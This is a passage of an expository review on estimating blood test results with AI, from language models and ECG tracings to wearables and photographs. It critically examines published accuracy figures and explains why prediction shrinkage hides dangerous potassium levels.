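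GPT-4o's percentage error was much closer to that of the other methods, at 19.7% compared with 17.6% for copying and 20.4% for XGBoost. The percentage error cannot exceed 200% for any one result, while the normalized error has no limit. Most of GPT-4o's predictions may therefore have been reasonable, with a few extreme ones accounting for most of its normalized error.

Im and colleagues found absurd answers from two smaller models, GPT-4o-mini and LLaMA-3.1, such as an arterial pH of 135 when the measured value was 7.2. A pH of 135 is impossible, but 135 would be an ordinary sodium result. The instructions asked for several results in a fixed order, so a model could make this kind of mistake by putting a value in the wrong position, even if its estimate of each value was reasonable. Asking for one result at a time, or rejecting impossible values, might have improved the scores considerably.

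*APRIL* (2025) tested somewhat newer models, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on predicting potassium and sodium after a treatment. It concludes that language models can predict these results well enough to help evaluate treatment policies from old records. This is an easier standard to meet than guiding one patient's care, because individual errors can partly cancel out over a large group. All of these models are now well out of date, so their scores are a poor guide to what the general-purpose models of late 2026 can do.

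## Estimating blood results from heart tracings, images and wearable sensors

A patient arriving at an emergency department for the first time may have no earlier test results for a model to use, but staff often record an electrocardiogram (ECG) within minutes, before drawing blood. An AI-ECG model estimates blood results from this tracing. Researchers have studied potassium most, because it directly affects the electrical signal that the ECG records.

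### How potassium changes the tracing

About 98% of the body's potassium is inside cells. Some of it leaks out through channels in the cell membrane and carries positive charge with it, which leaves the inside of a resting heart muscle cell at about −90 millivolts (mV) relative to the outside. The Nernst equation gives the voltage at which the negative charge inside pulls potassium back as fast as it diffuses out:

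voltage = 61.5 mV × log₁₀(potassium outside / potassium inside)

With typical potassium concentrations of 4 mmol/L outside the cell and 140 mmol/L inside, the resting voltage is −95 mV. If the outside concentration doubles to 8 mmol/L, the voltage is −76 mV, so a change that is tiny compared with the body's total potassium can shift it considerably.

*Hyperkalemia* (Hunter and Bailey, 2019) describes how high blood potassium affects the heartbeat. A heart muscle cell fires when its voltage rises to a threshold and sodium channels open. A moderate rise in potassium brings the resting voltage closer to that threshold, so the cells fire more readily and the signal spreads faster. The cells also recover sooner, and because a large mass of muscle recovers at once, the T wave on the ECG, which records the recovery of the heart's main pumping chambers, becomes tall and pointed.

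When potassium rises above about 8 mmol/L, the heart's electrical signal slows instead of speeding up, because sodium channels stop working when the resting voltage stays too high. The QRS complex, the sharp spike produced when the pumping chambers activate, then widens, and in extreme cases the whole tracing becomes a smooth wave. Low potassium has subtler effects, mainly a flatter T wave and sometimes a small extra wave after it.

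Many patients' tracings do not follow this pattern. Pilia, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Quantification and classification of potassium and calcium disorders with the electrocardiogram*, cite a study of 923 patients with severe hyperkalemia, of whom only 36.7% had the typical changes. Most of these patients had chronic kidney disease, which seems to make the changes less common. Other conditions can alter the same waves. Dialysis, for example, removes fluid as well as potassium, and losing fluid may itself make the QRS complex taller.

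People also differ, and one person's tracing can be misleading. *Comparison of an AI-enabled single-lead ECG monitor and point-of-care testing* (Chiang, Hsiao and colleagues, 2026) shows two tracings from a dialysis patient whose T wave was taller at a potassium of 3.10 mmol/L than at 5.19 mmol/L. The study's model misclassified the low result.

### Training a network on tracings and blood results

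A standard ECG has 12 leads, which record the heart's electrical activity from different angles. A ten-second recording at 500 readings per second contains 5,000 numbers per lead, or 60,000 in all. To train a model, researchers pair each tracing with a potassium result from about the same time. Lin and colleagues required the two to be within an hour of each other for their Taiwanese model.

Most AI-ECG models are convolutional neural networks. The first layer slides short filters along the tracing, and each filter gives a large output wherever the signal resembles the filter's shape, such as a steep upward slope. Later layers combine these outputs and can respond to longer patterns, such as a pointed T wave after a wide QRS complex. The last layer converts the combined outputs into a predicted potassium level or a probability of hyperkalemia. During training, a program compares the prediction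 with the laboratory result, adjusts the numbers in all the filters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this for the other tracings.

Because nobody programs the network to look at the T wave, it can pick up faint patterns spread over several leads, which older programs with fixed rules would miss. It can also pick up anything else that tends to accompany high potassium in the training data, such as the effects of long-standing kidney disease on the heart.

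Potassium can change between the heart tracing and the blood draw, particularly if treatment has started, so allowing a longer gap between the two provides more pairs for training but less accurate ones. Chiang's team had 3,836 measured pairs from dialysis sessions. They fitted a curve to the fall in potassium during each session and used it to create 107,954 pairs, so most of the potassium values their model learned from were estimates.

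In 2019, Galloway and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic published a study whose approach later work followed. Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus (2026), in *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, count it among the landmark studies of AI-ECG. The Mayo team trained a network on more than 1.5 million tracings from over 449,000 patients, then tested it using only two leads on patients with chronic kidney disease in Minnesota, Florida and Arizona. The AUROC ranged from 0.853 to 0.883.

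At a threshold that detected about 90% of hyperkalemia cases, specificity was 63% in Minnesota and 55% at the other two sites. In Minnesota, 2.6% of patients had hyperkalemia, which implies that about 6% of the alarms there were correct.

### What the potassium studies add up to

*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiography for Potassium Abnormality Detection and Estimation* (Kaur, Gill and colleagues, July 2026) reviewed 33 studies that compared AI readings of electrocardiograms with laboratory potassium measurements in adults. Of these, 28 tried to detect high potassium (hyperkalemia), 14 tried to detect low potassium (hypokalemia), 10 estimated the potassium value, and seven sorted patients into several potassium categories. Many studies did more than one.

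The AUROC for detecting hyperkalemia was often between the high 0.8s and the mid-0.9s. It was frequently below 0.8 for hypokalemia, as expected from its subtler effects on the heart tracing.

Kaur and colleagues rated only four of the studies at low risk of bias. They rated six at high risk and 23 as unclear, mostly because the reports left out details such as the time between the tracing and the blood test. Some researchers had also chosen clear-cut cases or used equal numbers of patients with normal and abnormal results. Either choice makes a model look better than it would in an ordinary emergency department. Several small studies of this kind reported accuracies of 96% to 98%, while larger and more representative ones had AUROCs of about 0.85 to 0.92.

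Eighteen of the 33 studies included only development or internal testing, and few reported calibration. Only two examined more than accuracy. One was a randomized trial of alerts, and the other studied monitoring during treatment for severe hyperkalemia. Kaur and colleagues did not calculate a pooled average because they found no group of studies that was both similar enough and independent enough to combine. Several teams had reused the same patients or built on the same earlier model. The review may also have missed some studies because Kaur and colleagues had no access to Embase, Scopus or Web of Science.

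#### The size of the errors

In the studies that estimated a potassium value, the mean absolute error was about 0.26 to 0.53 mmol/L. Potassium varies so little that guessing the same value for everyone can give a similar error. If healthy people's results follow a bell curve with the Seoul laboratory's reference interval of 3.5 to 5.1 mmol/L, guessing 4.3 for all of them would give an average error of about 0.33. The error would be larger for hospital patients, whose results are more spread out. Still, it is hard to tell from the average error alone how much information a model gets from the tracing.

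A model with a large average error can still be fairly good at finding severe cases. Lin (2020) reported that an early Taiwanese model, ECG12Net, had an average error of 0.531 mmol/L on 13,222 tracings. It detected 84.5% of severe hyperkalemia cases, and its specificity for hyperkalemia was 96.0%.

#### Alarms and all-clears

Kaur and colleagues found that negative predictions were nearly always right and positive ones were usually wrong. The table lists their examples for hyperkalemia. They gave no negative predictive values for the patients with advanced kidney disease.

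| Patients | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Unselected | 1.4% | 99.9% |
| Emergency department | 3% | 99.8% |
| Intensive care | 13.2% | 99.4% |
| Emergency department, advanced kidney disease | about 15% | not given |
| Intensive care, advanced kidney disease | about 29% | not given |

The model in the first row performed well by the usual measures. *AI-enhanced non-invasive monitoring of critical biochemical analytes in perioperative care* lists an AUROC of 0.945, a sensitivity of 90.1% and a specificity of 85%. If those figures apply to the same patients as the predictive values, about 24 in 10,000 had hyperkalemia. The model would find 22 of those 24 and raise about 1,500 false alarms.

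The negative predictive value is again high mostly because hyperkalemia is rare. Predicting that none of these patients had it would be right 99.8% of the time.

For this reason, the review's conclusion that AI-ECG works mainly as a rule-out tool needs some care. Doctors want to rule out hyperkalemia in patients who might well have it, and a negative result is less reliable in those patients. In Chiang and colleagues' dialysis study, where potassium was low in 38% of the comparison measurements, the negative predictive value was only 83%, so about one negative result in six was wrong. They call this value "clinically reassuring", which seems too optimistic.

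#### Comparison with doctors and bedside blood tests

AI-ECG does much better than doctors reading the same tracings. In one study in the review, a smartphone program had an AUROC of about 0.90 for hyperkalemia, compared with 0.66 for the consensus of emergency physicians, who detected about 20% of cases. But doctors do not normally diagnose hyperkalemia from the tracing alone, and many hospitals have a bedside analyzer that measures potassium in a small blood sample within minutes.

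In a critical-care study that Kaur and colleagues cite, bedside testing had a higher AUROC for hyperkalemia (0.933) than AI-ECG (0.884). Both gave results about 35 minutes before the central laboratory.

Chiang and colleagues found a far wider gap when they looked for low potassium during dialysis. They trained a model on 45 patients and tested it on 29 others, using one ECG lead from a bedside monitor. At 231 time points, they had an AI-ECG estimate, a bedside test result and a central laboratory result. The AUROC for hypokalemia was 0.722 for AI-ECG and 0.996 for the bedside test, and the average errors were 0.679 and 0.201 mmol/L. When the laboratory potassium was 3.0 mmol/L, the model overestimated it by 1.1 mmol/L on average, which would make a low result look normal.

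The study was small, and its model used boosted trees on T-wave measurements instead of a deep network trained on a huge archive, so better models may narrow the gap. But Chiang's team excluded patients with pacemakers, atrial fibrillation or a previous heart attack, whose tracings would probably have been harder to read. A bedside analyzer is the better way to measure a patient's potassium when one is available. AI-ECG may still be useful where there is no analyzer, or for monitoring patients continuously between blood draws.

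### From potassium to whole panels of tests

An ECG tracing that contains information about potassium may also contain information about other analytes. The most obvious candidate is NT-proBNP, a protein fragment that heart muscle releases under strain and that doctors use to diagnose heart failure. A strained heart also tends to have an abnormal tracing, so the ECG may reflect NT-proBNP levels even though it does not detect the protein.

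In *CardioLab*, Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff (2024) trained boosted trees on nine standard ECG measurements, such as the timing of the QRS complex, along with the patient's age, sex, race and vital signs. Each tree split the data only once. The AUROC was 0.866 for high NT-proBNP and 0.738 for high creatinine.

A second *CardioLab* paper (2024) used the full tracing and a deep network, and added height and weight. The figures rose to 0.882 and 0.797. Predictions for 23 of 137 kinds of abnormality had an AUROC clearly above 0.70.

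Neither paper reports how accurate the models would have been without the ECG, and for some tests the other inputs may account for much of the accuracy. For example, in both papers any hemoglobin under about 13.7 g/dL counted as low, which included 72% of the results in the first. Women normally have lower hemoglobin than men, so a model given the patient's sex can predict this "abnormality" to some extent without the ECG.

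A model can predict that NT-proBNP is high without coming close to the actual value. *ECG for laboratory values* (Palanchuk, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at the same German university, reports an AUROC for NT-proBNP of 0.876 with 12 leads and 0.849 with one. The estimated values were off by an average of 514 and 535 pg/mL, more than the 300 pg/mL cutoff doctors commonly use to rule out acute heart failure.

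Bedside monitors and most watches record one lead rather than the standard twelve, so several groups have tried to estimate blood results from that lead alone. In *AnyECG-Lab*, Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried to predict 108 kinds of laboratory abnormality from one lead recorded by monitors in Stanford's emergency department. The AUROC was at least 0.65 for 33 of them and below 0.55 for 16.

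The reported confidence intervals are very narrow, such as 0.712 to 0.715 for low potassium, apparently because millions of ten-second segments from about 32,000 patients were counted as separate observations. The training and test groups also add up to about 3,000 more patients than the whole data set, so some patients were presumably in both. Either problem could make the results look more reliable than they are.

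### ECG-LabWAS: one model in two hospitals

An overlapping group of researchers then ran a more careful version. *ECG-LabWAS* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) again used one lead and no other information about the patient, but it kept the training and test patients separate and counted each patient once in the main results. The researchers started with ECGFounder, a network that some of them had already helped train on 10.8 million tracings, and trained it further on tracings from 22,275 Stanford patients, paired with blood results from within an hour of the tracing. They then tested the finished model, unchanged, on 115,921 patients in the Boston database MIMIC-IV. This is external validation, meaning a test on patients from an institution that supplied no training data.

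The model covered 50 tests and 89 kinds of abnormality, since most test results can be too high or too low. The shortlist included only abnormalities with an AUROC above 0.60, a statistically convincing result and enough patients in both hospitals. Thirty-three abnormalities made the shortlist, with an average AUROC of 0.692 at Stanford and 0.675 in Boston. The table lists some of them.

| Abnormal result | AUROC, Stanford | AUROC, Boston | Share abnormal, Stanford / Boston |
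|---|---|---|---|
| High NT-proBNP | 0.841 | 0.838 | 75% / 85% |
| High troponin (a sign of heart muscle damage) | 0.769 | 0.740 | 11% / 23% |
| High creatinine | 0.755 | 0.731 | 14% / 16% |
| Low potassium | 0.713 | 0.710 | 9% / 7% |
| High potassium | 0.715 | 0.637 | 6% / 9% |

Liu and colleagues used data from both hospitals to choose the shortlist, so these figures probably overstate performance slightly. Even so, most of them are modest.

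The Boston model was much worse at detecting high potassium than the Mayo model, which had an AUROC of at least 0.853. The Mayo model used two leads, was trained on far more data and predicted only potassium. It also looked for potassium above 5.5 mmol/L, and milder elevations are harder to see in a tracing. A hospital that wanted to detect high potassium would have little reason to choose the general Boston model.

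An abnormality can be missing from the shortlist even if the tracing contains information about it. For instance, emergency doctors at Stanford rarely ordered thyroid tests, so the model had few examples to learn from. In Boston, where there were enough patients, it reached an AUROC of 0.673 for a high level of one thyroid hormone, which speeds up the heart.

### One signal behind many predictions

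Liu and colleagues also asked whether the model was detecting 33 separate abnormalities or repeatedly detecting something the abnormalities had in common. For each abnormality, they set the model to flag as many patients as actually had it. Then, for every pair of abnormalities, they calculated the φ coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables, once for the measured results and once for the predictions.

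In Boston, the average size of φ was 0.12 for the measured results and 0.25 for the predictions, so the predicted abnormalities were about twice as strongly correlated as the real ones. The Stanford figures were almost the same. The largest differences involved pairs of abnormalities that are largely unrelated. For example, φ for a wide variation in red-cell size and a high anion gap was 0.07 in the blood tests but 0.59 in the predictions.

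A single underlying factor accounted for 59% of the variation in the 33 prediction scores. This factor is most likely general severity of illness. In a patient with advanced heart failure, for example, the tracing may show a fast heart rate and a strained heart, and such patients often have high creatinine, low albumin and low sodium. A network trained to predict all three can reduce its errors by using the same signs of illness each time, without finding anything specific to any one of them. Age probably contributes too, since it affects both the tracing and many blood results.

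#### Evidence that the models detect illness in general

The predictions were also related to patients' risk of death. The modified Glasgow Prognostic Score, which ranges from 0 to 2, normally uses measured levels of albumin and C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation. Liu and colleagues calculated it from predicted levels instead, and the result matched the real score in only half of 1,214 cases. Even so, the share of patients who died in the hospital rose from 1.6% at a predicted score of 0 to 4.6% at 1 and 7.7% at 2. The predicted score was a fair guide to who was very ill, but a poor substitute for the two blood tests.

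Lin and colleagues had found something similar for potassium. High and low values were both associated with worse outcomes, more strongly when potassium was estimated from the ECG than when it was measured in blood. An estimate that reflected only potassium should predict poor outcomes hardly any better than the measurement does. The estimate may also reflect how ill the patient is, or some of the high laboratory results may have come from red cells bursting in the sample tube, which does not affect the heart.

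Some predictions did contain information specific to one abnormality. For 19 of the 33 abnormalities in Boston, the model's score for that abnormality identified it better than any of the other 32 scores did. Low potassium stood out because its own score had an AUROC 0.074 higher than that of the best alternative score, which fits low potassium's direct effect on heart cells. The scores for high NT-proBNP, troponin and creatinine also contained some specific information.

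The model's low-chloride score identified patients with low sodium better than its low-sodium score did. Similarly, its low-albumin score identified patients with low calcium better than its low-calcium score did.

#### Why the predictions do not add up

Several predicted results from one tracing are therefore not independent pieces of evidence. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 10% chance of a serious infection, or odds of 1 to 9. An AI-ECG model then predicts a high white-cell count, low albumin and a high anion gap. Suppose each of these predictions is three times as common in patients with a serious infection as in patients without one.

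If the three predictions were independent, the doctor could multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which would bring them to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. But if all three come from the same sign of illness in the tracing, the second and third add no information. The doctor should then multiply by 3 only once, which gives odds of 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. A real model falls somewhere between these extremes. By one standard measure, Liu and colleagues' 33 scores varied about as much as 2.5 independent scores would.

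Measured results can also be related, since one disease often disturbs several of them. But the laboratory measures each analyte separately, so a very sick patient's potassium can come back normal, which is useful for the doctor to know. A model that responds mainly to how sick the patient looks is more likely to flag the potassium as abnormal along with the other results.

Double counting can also happen inside a risk score. The systemic inflammatory response syndrome (SIRS) criteria, an older screen for severe infection, give one point each for an abnormal temperature, breathing rate, heart rate and white-cell count. Liu and colleagues built a version that took the heart rate from the ECG and predicted the white-cell count from the same ECG. If the network uses a fast heart rate as a sign of an abnormal white-cell count, the fast heart rate can add two points to the score.

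In intensive care, the predicted and measured white-cell categories agreed only 53% of the time, little better than chance. The combined score still separated patients into two groups, with hospital mortality of 18.9% and 5.8%, but Liu and colleagues think this separation came mainly from the vital signs and heart rate.

A doctor who has already looked at the tracing faces the same problem. If pointed T waves have made the doctor suspect hyperkalemia, a high potassium predicted from that tracing partly repeats the same evidence, whereas a blood test would add new evidence.

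### Wearable sensors

Most wearables provide weaker information than a hospital ECG. In 2021, Dunn and colleagues used skin temperature, heart rate, physical activity and the skin's electrical conductance to predict 44 common blood results. According to *Update on Patient Self-Testing with Portable and Wearable Devices*, the correlation between predicted and measured results was below 0.5 for every test and exceeded 0.4 only for hemoglobin and the red-cell count. Even a correlation of 0.5 would explain just a quarter of the variation between results. Predictions this inaccurate might help show that a person's health has changed, but they could not replace any of the 44 tests.

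The same review criticizes smartwatches whose makers advertise blood values that the devices estimate rather than measure. The US Food and Drug Administration has warned against watches and rings marketed as measuring glucose without piercing the skin.

Watches that record an ECG do better for potassium, at least in patients who often have abnormal levels. In 40 patients with kidney failure, a model using smartwatch tracings had an AUROC of 0.831 for hyperkalemia and an average error of 0.58 mmol/L. That error is too large for adjusting treatment, but such a watch might prompt a patient to get a blood test between dialysis sessions.

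Pulse sensors, which shine light through the skin, might also be used to estimate blood results. *AI-enhanced non-invasive monitoring of critical biochemical analytes in perioperative care* lists one such model with an AUROC of 0.877 for hyperkalemia. Its sensitivity was only 53%, and the entry doesn't include the number of patients, so the result is hard to interpret.

### Photographs of nails and eyes

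Photographs have a more direct link to one blood result, hemoglobin, which makes blood red. Doctors have long looked for pale nail beds and inner eyelids as signs of anemia. *Smartphone app for non-invasive detection of anemia using only patient-sourced photos* (Mannino and colleagues, 2018) describes an app that estimates hemoglobin from the color of the fingernail beds. In 100 people, the app detected 97% of those with hemoglobin under 12.5 g/dL, and its estimates were generally within 2.4 g/dL of the measured result.

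With that margin, a person with a measured hemoglobin of 11 g/dL could get an estimate anywhere from 8.6, which is serious anemia, to 13.4, which is normal for a woman. When the team calibrated the app with each patient's own blood results, the margin shrank to 0.92 g/dL, but they tried this with only four patients. As with laboratory records, a person's own earlier results seem to help a great deal.

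Photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, also contain some information about hemoglobin. Mitani and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of anaemia from retinal fundus images via deep learning*, tested a network on 11,388 participants in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. A model that combined the photographs with basic details such as age and sex had an average error of 0.63 g/dL and an AUROC of 0.88 for anemia, so the photographs account for only part of this accuracy. The participants were mostly healthy volunteers, whose hemoglobin varies less than that of hospital patients, which makes a small average error easier to achieve.

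## Why small average errors can hide dangerous ones

Most patients have ordinary results, so a model can have a small average error even if it does badly on the few who are in danger. Fat in a blood sample can make the hemoglobin result too high, and *Routine CBC–based machine learning for individualized correction of lipemia-induced hemoglobin bias* describes a model that predicts the size of this bias as a percentage. Across 283 samples, the model's mean error was only −0.02 percentage points because its overestimates and underestimates nearly canceled. But its mean absolute error was 0.81 points in the 202 mildest samples and 3.13 in the 31 most severe, where the correction mattered most.

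When a model's inputs do not fully determine a test result, the predictions with the smallest squared error lie closer to the average than the true values do. This is called shrinkage toward the average. Poor training can contribute to the problem, but shrinkage occurs even in a well-trained model.

### Why the best prediction is an average

Developers usually train or select models to minimize squared error, which counts an error of 2 four times as much as an error of 1. Mamandipoor and colleagues, for example, chose the settings of their intensive-care models this way.

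Suppose ten patients have heart tracings that a model cannot tell apart. Nine have a potassium of 4.0 mmol/L and one has 6.0, but the model must give all ten the same prediction. If it predicts 4.0, the squared errors add up to 4.0. If it predicts 6.0, they add up to 36. The total is smallest, at 3.6, when it predicts the average of the ten, 4.2. Without more information, a model that minimizes squared error will therefore predict 4.2 for the patient in danger.

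The same holds for any group of patients who look alike to the model. If c is the prediction they all receive, then

average squared error = variance of their true values + (their average − c)²

The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, does not depend on c. The second term is zero when c equals the group's average, so the average is the best prediction. Statisticians call it the conditional mean because it is the mean among patients with the same inputs. Minimizing the absolute error instead would not help, because the best prediction would then be the group's median, 4.0, which stays the same however high the tenth patient's potassium is.

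The total variation between patients has two parts, the variation between these group averages and the variation left within the groups. A model that predicts the group averages captures the first part, and R² is that part's share of the total. So

variance of the predictions = R² × variance of the true values

Unless R² is 1, the predictions are less spread out than the truth.

More training data removes the shrinkage only if it teaches the model to use its inputs better. Ting (2024), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values*, worked out what happens when the input itself is noisy, as a heart tracing is. In the simplest case, with one input and perfectly measured results, the predictions vary by only a fraction of the true variation:

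fraction = 1 / (1 + (noise / true spread of the input)²)

The loss is 1% if the noise is a tenth of the true spread, and 50% if the two are equal. Under the formula, the loss does not depend on the number of training examples. The effect also persisted when Ting trained on evenly spread values, with as many extreme cases as ordinary ones.

Ting, an astronomer, calls this a bias. *Predicting the global far-infrared SED of galaxies via machine learning techniques* (2019) describes the same pattern in a neural network and argues that it is not a bias, because the true values of the cases that receive a given prediction average out to that prediction. The disagreement comes from grouping the cases differently. Measured results can average exactly 5.0 among patients with a predicted potassium of 5.0, which is good calibration, while the same model's predictions are too low on average for patients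 whose potassium really is 6.0.

### A worked example with potassium

Suppose potassium has a mean of 4.2 mmol/L and a standard deviation of 0.5, and a model predicts it with an R² of 0.36. These figures are realistic for emergency patients. *ECG-Based Electrolyte Prediction* (von Bachmann, Gedon and colleagues, 2022) reports a mean of 3.99 and a standard deviation of 0.50 in Stockholm, and *Comparison of sodium and potassium measurements in the emergency department* reports 4.05 and 0.53.

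The standard deviation is then √0.36 × 0.5 = 0.3 for the predictions and √0.64 × 0.5 = 0.4 for the errors. If both are normally distributed, the mean absolute error is about 0.8 times the standard deviation of the errors, or 0.32 mmol/L. That is within the range of 0.26 to 0.53 that Kaur and colleagues found for AI-ECG models. Guessing 4.2 for everyone would give a mean absolute error of 0.40.

Now take the patients whose true potassium is 6.0, which is 1.8 above the mean. On average, the prediction moves only 36% of the way there:

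average prediction = 4.2 + 0.36 × (6.0 − 4.2) = 4.85

The predictions for these patients average 4.85, with a standard deviation of 0.24. A prediction of 5.5 or more is at least 2.7 standard deviations above that average, so only about 1 in 300 of them gets a prediction that high. The rest have a dangerous potassium level but a prediction that looks normal or slightly high.

The table repeats the calculation for other values of R².

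| R² | Mean absolute error (mmol/L) | Average prediction when the true value is 6.0 | Share of these patients predicted at 5.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always guessing 4.2) | 0.40 | 4.20 | 0% |
| 0.36 | 0.32 | 4.85 | 0.3% |
| 0.64 | 0.24 | 5.35 | 27% |
| 0.81 | 0.17 | 5.66 | 79% |

Even a model with an average error of 0.24, lower than that of any AI-ECG model in Kaur's review, would predict a potassium under 5.5 for most patients whose actual level is 6.0.

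Dividing each prediction's distance from 4.2 by 0.36 would stretch the predictions back out, so that patients with a true value of 6.0 would get 6.0 on average, but it would also magnify the scatter. The average error would rise to 0.53, worse than guessing, and about 6% of all patients would have a prediction of 5.5 or more, when only 0.5% really have a potassium that high.

#### What heavier tails would change

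Real potassium results do not follow a bell curve at the extremes. The assumed curve puts 0.5% of patients at 5.5 mmol/L or more, while Lin and colleagues found 1.4% to 2.1%. The curve puts about one patient in 500,000 at 6.5 mmol/L or more, compared with one in 238 at the Taipei emergency department described below.

These heavier tails can make shrinkage better or worse, depending on their cause. Suppose 1% of patients have kidney failure and an average potassium of 6.2. If the model can reliably identify them from the tracing, it can predict about 6.2 for each, with little shrinkage. If a tracing is equally likely to come from a patient with kidney failure or a healthy one, the best single prediction is 5.2, a level that few patients in either group have. If the high result has a cause that can't be detected from the inputs, such as red cells bursting in the tube, the prediction stays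 near 4.2.

Severe hyperkalemia often changes the ECG tracing enough for a model to detect it. In the Taipei study, 326 of 348 patients (94%) with a measured potassium of at least 6.5 had an AI-ECG estimate of 5.5 or more. Under the worked example's assumptions, only about 4% of such patients would get an estimate that high. The example therefore underestimates how often a model would detect severe cases that show on the tracing, though the Taipei estimates still fell short of the measured values.

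### Severe hyperkalemia in Taipei

*Monitoring serum potassium concentration in patients with severe hyperkalemia* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examines whether AI-ECG could track potassium during treatment. The study applied the ECG12Net model to two and a half years of past records from a teaching hospital's emergency department. It included 76 patients who had a measured potassium of at least 6.5 mmol/L, an AI-ECG estimate of at least 5.5 mmol/L, and at least two further pairs of ECGs and blood tests within a day. Thirty-nine received only drugs, and 37 also had dialysis.

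Before treatment, the measured potassium averaged 7.4 and the estimate 6.8. Chen and colleagues report that in hyperkalemia the model's estimates ranged from 5.5 to 7.5, while the laboratory values ranged from 5.5 to 10.0. Shrinkage only partly explains the narrower range. The developers had also capped the output at 7.5, based on the values in the training data, so a patient with a potassium of 9 could not get an estimate above 7.5. Some types of model have such a limit built in. *A Machine Learning Method to Infer Fundamental Stellar Parameters* (2014) points out that a random forest cannot predict a value outside the range of its training data because it only averages values from that range.

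Because the estimates ran low, Chen and colleagues counted an estimate of 5.5 or more as a sign of severe hyperkalemia, although the laboratory definition was 6.5. In the 153 pairs recorded during and after treatment, this rule detected 26 of the 30 severe results (a sensitivity of 86.7%) and raised 47 false alarms among the other 123 (a specificity of 61.8%). Calcium may explain some of the missed cases, since doctors give it to protect the heart and it can make the tracing look better without lowering potassium.

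#### Agreement limits

Chen and colleagues compared the two methods with a Bland-Altman analysis, a standard way to check whether one measurement can replace another. For each pair of values, the researcher plots the difference against the average. The mean difference shows whether one method generally gives higher values. The limits of agreement are the mean difference plus and minus 1.96 standard deviations of the differences, and they contain about 95% of the differences if these follow a bell curve.

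The AI-ECG potassium estimates were on average 0.209 mmol/L lower than the measured values, with limits of agreement from −1.96 to 1.54. If these limits hold, an estimate of 5.5 could correspond to a measured potassium anywhere from 4.0, which is normal, to 7.5, which can be fatal. Chen and colleagues call this "substantial concordance," which is hard to accept for a drug or dialysis decision. The limits imply an average absolute error of roughly 0.7, about twice the 0.365 that Lin and colleagues reported for AI-ECG in emergency patients generally.

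The small mean difference is also misleading because errors in opposite directions cancel. In 18 patients tested shortly after dialysis, measured potassium had fallen from 7.3 to 4.1, but the estimate had fallen only from 6.6 to 5.0, so a doctor relying on it would have seen half of the real drop. The estimate was 0.7 too low before dialysis and 0.9 too high afterward.

Shrinkage would produce this pattern, but Chen and colleagues suggest that heart cells may also take longer to recover than the blood does. Their data are not enough to tell the two explanations apart. In three of the 76 patients, the estimate stayed high after the measured potassium returned to normal. All three had acute heart disease, and their estimates became normal within two weeks, once the disease had subsided. This suggests that heart disease can raise the model's estimate even when potassium is normal.

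The way Chen and colleagues selected patients probably made the agreement look better than it was. They excluded the 22 patients whose first estimate was under 5.5, arguing that a normal-looking tracing cannot be used to follow treatment. Excluding them makes sense for a study of monitoring, but these were the patients in whom the model had missed severe hyperkalemia. They also excluded another 250 patients who did not have enough matching tracings and blood tests.

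#### The same pattern at low potassium and in other tests

The dialysis model that Chiang and colleagues tested overestimated low potassium and underestimated higher values. When the laboratory potassium was 3.0 mmol/L, the model's estimate was 1.11 too high on average, and at 5.0 it was 0.43 too low. The estimates therefore averaged about 4.1 and 4.6, rising by only 0.23 for each 1.0 rise in measured potassium.

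In the worked example, this slope equals R², the square of the correlation between predicted and measured results. Chiang's team reported a rank correlation of 0.476, whose square is also 0.23. The match is partly luck, since rank correlation is a slightly different measure, but shrinkage seems to account for most of the pattern. In practice, the average error was 1.00 in patients with low potassium and 0.48 in the others.

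Keeping predictions close to the average can reduce a model's average error, but it doesn't guarantee a small one. *Camera-based HbA1c estimation using remote photoplethysmography* tested an app that estimates HbA1c, a marker of blood sugar over the past few months, from video of the skin. In 106 people, the laboratory results ranged from 5.1% to 13.5%, but the deployed model's predictions ranged only from 4.8% to 7.9%. Another version of the model predicted 8.5% or more for only one of the 23 people whose laboratory result was that high. Its average error was 1.48 percentage points, larger than the 1.31 from predicting an earlier group's average for everyone.

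### How much error a laboratory is allowed

US laboratories must analyze samples from an outside program, which sends at least five about three times a year and compares the results with target values. A potassium result must be within 0.3 mmol/L of the target (Federal Register, 2022). The limit used to be 0.5 mmol/L, and a laboratory must get four of the five samples right (College of American Pathologists, *Final CLIA PT Webinar*, 2024). The new limits took effect in July 2024 (CDC, *CLIA Proficiency Testing Final Rule*).

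The laboratory limit applies to nearly every result, while an average prediction error of 0.32 allows many much larger errors, so the two figures cannot be compared directly even though they are close. In the worked example, only 55% of predictions are within 0.3 of the true value, and guessing 4.2 for everyone would put 45% within that range. If the five samples came from ordinary patients, the model would get at least four right about a quarter of the time. But the rule also requires samples that cover the range doctors care about, and at a potassium of 6.0, only about one prediction in 5,000 would be close enough.

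The comparison is somewhat unfair because the outside program tests an analyzer on a fixed sample, whereas a patient's potassium can change between the heart tracing and the blood draw. Potassium can also change between bedside and central laboratory tests, but those results agree much more closely than the model's predictions do with laboratory results. *Comparison of sodium and potassium measurements in the emergency department* reports a median potassium difference of 0.12 across 5,622 pairs of bedside and central laboratory results taken up to two hours apart, with half of the differences between 0.05 and 0.22.

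### Lower cutoffs, classifiers and weights

Shrinkage pulls predictions closer together but keeps them in the same order, so it does not affect the AUROC. A model can rank patients well and still never predict a value above 6. If the aim is to find patients with high potassium, the simplest remedy is to lower the cutoff, as in Taipei. In the worked example, a cutoff of 4.54 would catch 90% of patients with a true value of 6.0. It would also flag 13% of all patients, and nearly all of those flagged would have potassium under 5.5.

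Developers can also train a separate classifier to estimate the probability of a dangerous result rather than the potassium value. Such a model does not have to distinguish 4.0 from 4.3. But its probabilities will also be low if the inputs contain little information about potassium. With the information in the worked example, a patient with a predicted potassium of 4.85 has only a 0.2% chance of a true value of 6.0 or more. That is about 13 times the average patient's chance, and an alarm would have to go off at probabilities this small to be useful.

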